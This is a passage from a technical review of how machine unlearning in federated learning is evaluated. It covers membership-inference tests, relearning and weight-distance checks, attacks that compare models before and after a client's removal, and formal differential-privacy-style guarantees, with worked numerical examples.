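On CIFAR-10, projected ascent preserved accuracy but left the removed examples easy to recognise. It also removed too little on evenly divided CIFAR-100. NoT brought the attack close to chance, but on Fashion-MNIST it also halved the model's accuracy, and an attack has less information to use when the model classifies poorly. The competing method had no general advantage. Its three variants scored between 52.4% and 64.6% against the same attack on CIFAR-10.

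The MNIST result may be uninformative, because the comparison includes no retrained model and no attack score for the original model. That score might also have been near 50% on such easy images. A score of 50% is the right target when the client's images and the test images are alike. With uneven data, though, even a retrained model responds differently to the two groups, and an attack can detect that difference without any trace of the client. On unevenly divided CIFAR-100, the loss-based attack in the FedQUIT experiments flagged only 32.0% of the target client's examples in the retrained model.

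On CIFAR-100 with five clients, NoT cut the backdoor success rate from 72.1% to 0.6%. This drop alone doesn't show that the client's influence was removed because, as Karimian and colleagues caution, a damaged model may rarely predict the attacker's label.

Another problem with near-chance scores is that an attack can do little better than guessing on single examples and still detect whether a whole client took part. Suppose an attack flags 52% of training examples and 48% of other examples, so it is right 52% of the time. For one photograph, this is almost useless. For a client with 5,000 photographs, the attack would flag about 2,600 if the client took part and 2,400 if it didn't, with a standard deviation of about 35 if the errors were independent. Errors on similar photographs aren't independent, so the real signal would be weaker, but it could still reveal the client.

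### When errors cancel in an average

Suppose a client has four photographs, each with one of two possible labels. The table shows the probability that each model assigns to the correct label.

| Photograph | Retrained model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.99 |

The unlearned model still has a low loss on D, an odd picture that it would not have learned from any other client's data. Its loss on B is higher than the retrained model's, so the unlearning removed too much there. Forget accuracy, average loss and a simple membership test do not reveal either error. Both models classify two of the four photographs correctly and have an average loss of 0.79, and an attack that flags every photograph with a loss below 0.25 flags two for each model (A and B for the retrained model, A and D for the unlearned one).

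Someone who knows what to expect of each photograph can still easily recognise B and D. Let $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, and suppose that $s$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 across retraining runs. In the unlearned model, $s$ is then about 12 standard deviations above its usual value for D and about 6 below it for B.

### Testing each example separately

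Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built a membership test on this idea. For each example, the tester trains many models that learned the example and then unlearned it, and many that never used it. The tester fits a bell curve to the values of $s$ in each group and computes

$$\Lambda = \frac{\text{density of } s \text{ among models that unlearned the example}}{\text{density of } s \text{ among models that never used it}}$$

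for the model under test. If $\Lambda$ is above 1, the tester concludes that the example was once in the training data.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and, for each classifier, ran each unlearning method on 40 different sets of 200 images. Against the two best methods, a simple attack was right less than 55% of the time. The test for individual examples beat guessing by two to three times as large a margin.

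In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) looked for the examples most at risk by trying to remove 600 images that models tend to memorise, and 600 that they don't, from a CIFAR-10 model. One method was gradient ascent followed by training on the retained data, the centralised equivalent of ascent and recovery. Another, Scrub, trains the model to produce outputs that differ from its original ones on the removed data. The two methods' forget accuracies differed from the retrained model's by similar amounts, 7.75 and 7.5 points. But when the test was set to wrongly flag 1% of unused images, it detected 22.75% of the memorised images after ascent and 8.53% after Scrub. It detected none of the other 600 after either method, so an average over all 1,200 would have understated the risk to the memorised images.

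Over-forgetting shows up clearly in this kind of test. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on texts that included 100 strings of random characters, then trained it further on the retained texts only. The strings were hardest to identify after two passes through the data. By the tenth pass they were as easy to identify as before unlearning, because their loss had become abnormally high. Hayes and colleagues tried leaving each string out of further unlearning once its loss passed the average for models that had never seen it. The losses of many strings kept rising anyway as the model unlearned the others, and the attack was still right more than 75% of the time.

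This result matters for the unlearning coefficient because the same coefficient applies to all of a client's examples. A strength that suits a typical photograph will be too weak for some and too strong for others.

Removing data can also harm the examples that are retained. The test of Hayes and colleagues identified nearly 70% of the retained examples with more confidence after a method that combined ascent on the removed data with descent on the rest. Naderloui and colleagues found that, after ascent on CIFAR-10, accuracy on memorised images that the model was supposed to keep was 62.5%, compared with 96.2% for a retrained model. In a federation, such images would belong to clients who had not requested any removal.

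#### Hiding an example and matching retraining

Naderloui and colleagues separate two questions that most papers treat as one. An outsider wants to know whether the model was once trained on a particular example, while an auditor wants to know whether the model handles that example as a retrained model would. After one method, which removes the smallest weights and then trains on the retained data, the outsider's test was right 54.4% of the time and the auditor's 81.1%. The outsider could therefore learn little about which examples had been unlearned, but the model still clearly differed from a retrained one. Much of that difference isn't a residual trace by the definition used here, though it may matter to a regulator who expects the equivalent of retraining.

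Tests of individual examples can underestimate exposure if the bell curve they use fits badly after unlearning, so a failed attack doesn't rule out that another might succeed. The tests also take a lot of computation. Naderloui and colleagues needed 90 extra models, and Hayes and colleagues used thousands. A federation's server couldn't train these models anyway, because it doesn't have the clients' data.

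The departing client can run a check that takes less computation. As Romandini and colleagues explain, in VeriFi the client tracks "markers", the examples whose loss was highest or varied most between rounds. Markers are more informative than randomly selected examples, but without a retrained model the client still doesn't know what loss they should have.

### Speed of relearning and distance between weights

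A model can produce the right outputs and still have weights that make the removed behaviour easy to restore. In the three-weight model, where the backdoor's strength is $a \times b$, suppose a reversal lowers $a$ to 0, and recovery training then raises $c$ to 1 and leaves $b$ at 1. The resulting model gives the same outputs as a retrained model with $a = c = 0.5$ and $b = 0$. Both classify ordinary images correctly and ignore the trigger.

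Training on triggered images distinguishes the unlearned model from the retrained one. With the loss $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$, one small step with learning rate $\eta$ raises the backdoor's strength by $\eta$ in the unlearned model but only by $\eta/4$ in the retrained one. The unlearned model still contained a dormant trigger detector, which no test of outputs could have found. The ordinary pictures that models came to recognize again in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments may have left similar traces.

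Fast relearning of the client's data is evidence of a trace only if a model retrained without the client learns that data more slowly under the same settings. When other clients hold similar data, the retrained model will also learn the target client's examples quickly. Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either, because a model that has forgotten too much has more to relearn. The test also requires the data that the client wanted erased.

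Distance between weights is even harder to interpret, because two retrained models can themselves lie far apart. Hayes and colleagues add that nobody knows how small the distance would need to be. A small distance can also mislead. *f-FUM* cites research in which models trained on datasets with no shared examples reached nearly identical weights.

### What the change between two models reveals

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that even retraining a model without an example can expose that example to an observer who has queried the model before and after the removal. An attack's score is the chance that it ranks a removed example above one that the model never used, so guessing scores 0.5. For a decision tree that had memorised little, an ordinary membership attack on the original model scored close to 0.5. Using both models' outputs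 raised the score to 0.89.

In the one-weight model, an observer learns nothing about a departed client from the final weight of 2 alone, but an observer who also knows that the weight used to be 6 can tell that a client with a much higher preferred value has left.

Federated learning makes this worse, because the server sends the global model to clients in every round. A retained client that took part just before and just after a removal has both versions of the model. If the server used one of PUF's special rounds for a single client, the difference between the two versions is exactly that client's last update times the coefficient. In ordinary training, averaging would have hidden the update among nine others. A regular PUF round also averages updates, which gives some protection, but the departing client's update has much more weight than any other.

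Several studies have measured what such changes give away:

- *Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning* (2025) tested whether an attacker could work out the labels of the removed data. *Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning* (2025) reports a 100% success rate for whole clients with similar data. When a client removed only 1% of its data, the rate was between 62.3% and 93%.
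- Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning*, found that a server which follows the rules but keeps records can recover recognisable features of removed images.
- *DRAUN* (2025) cites earlier work in which deleted data could be reconstructed exactly even from linear regression, so a simple model is no protection.
- The retained data are at risk too. In *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025), a measure that used both models identified retained examples better than the confidence of either model alone.

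Defences exist, but they have drawbacks. Chen and colleagues found that publishing only the predicted label stopped their attack, as did training with differential privacy. Publishing only the label doesn't help when clients receive the whole model. Zhou and Zhu tried adding noise to the updates sent during unlearning, and dropping the less important parts of them. Both methods reduced the leak but could make the model worse.

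### What a formal guarantee would state

Every test so far can reveal a trace, but none can show that there isn't one. A formal guarantee works the other way round, by limiting what any test could find. Let $U$ be the model that the removal procedure produces and $R$ the model that retraining produces, both random. A typical guarantee says that for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R \in S] + \delta$$

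and that the same holds with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. This is the form of guarantee that SIFU aims at. It describes the procedure and not any single model, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting the weights.

Under an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ unlearning guarantee, a test that raises a false alarm on 1% of retrained models can detect at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ per cent of unlearned ones, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and negligible $\delta$, this limit is about 1.65%, far below the 22.75% that Naderloui and colleagues detected after gradient ascent.

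Such guarantees usually need noise, and they are rare for large networks because they need so much of it. At the level worked out for SIFU, the noise added to each weight is 9.7 times the bound on the distance between the two models. Across the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, that noise moves the model by about 32,000 times the bound. The result would be usable only if the two models were already extremely close.

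PUF adds no noise, apart from the random order of batches, which isn't matched to anything it would need to hide, and it has no bound on the distance to the retrained model. The limit on the length of a new update bounds the distance from the *original* model, and the example of the newcomer who had contributed nothing showed that the two distances are different. FedQUIT has a similar theorem, which limits how far one round of unlearning can move the weights. This helps to show that training can resume safely, but a model close to the original isn't necessarily close to the retrained one.

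A federation can also build the guarantee into training with client-level differential privacy, which adds noise so that any one client's presence makes little difference to the model. Romandini and colleagues point out that the noise must be added from the start, that it can reduce accuracy, and that it doesn't remove a malicious client's contribution. Exact unlearning avoids noise by retraining whatever the removed data affected. Hayes and colleagues describe a version that trains separate models on separate parts of the data and retrains only the affected one. Ng and colleagues call exact unlearning the gold standard and note that approximate methods don't guarantee equivalence to retraining. Even an exact method leaves the difference between the models before and after removal visible.

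### The settings behind the evidence

The tests cover a narrow range of federations. Karimian and colleagues used five or ten clients, four small-image datasets and networks no larger than a ResNet-18. The FedQUIT experiments used up to 100 clients and added bird photographs and a small text model. Real federations of phones can be thousands of times larger, with most clients absent from most rounds.

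The two studies with the strongest membership tests, by Hayes and colleagues and by Naderloui and colleagues, didn't use federated learning. Hayes and colleagues removed 200 of 25,000 images at a time, under 1% of the training data, while one of ten equal clients holds 10%. Both studies also tested language models, including a version of Google's PaLM 2 in Hayes and colleagues' study, but only to remove texts learned during fine-tuning. Neither study tested PUF, SATA or FedOSD, so no one has measured how many individual examples remain recognisable after those reversals.
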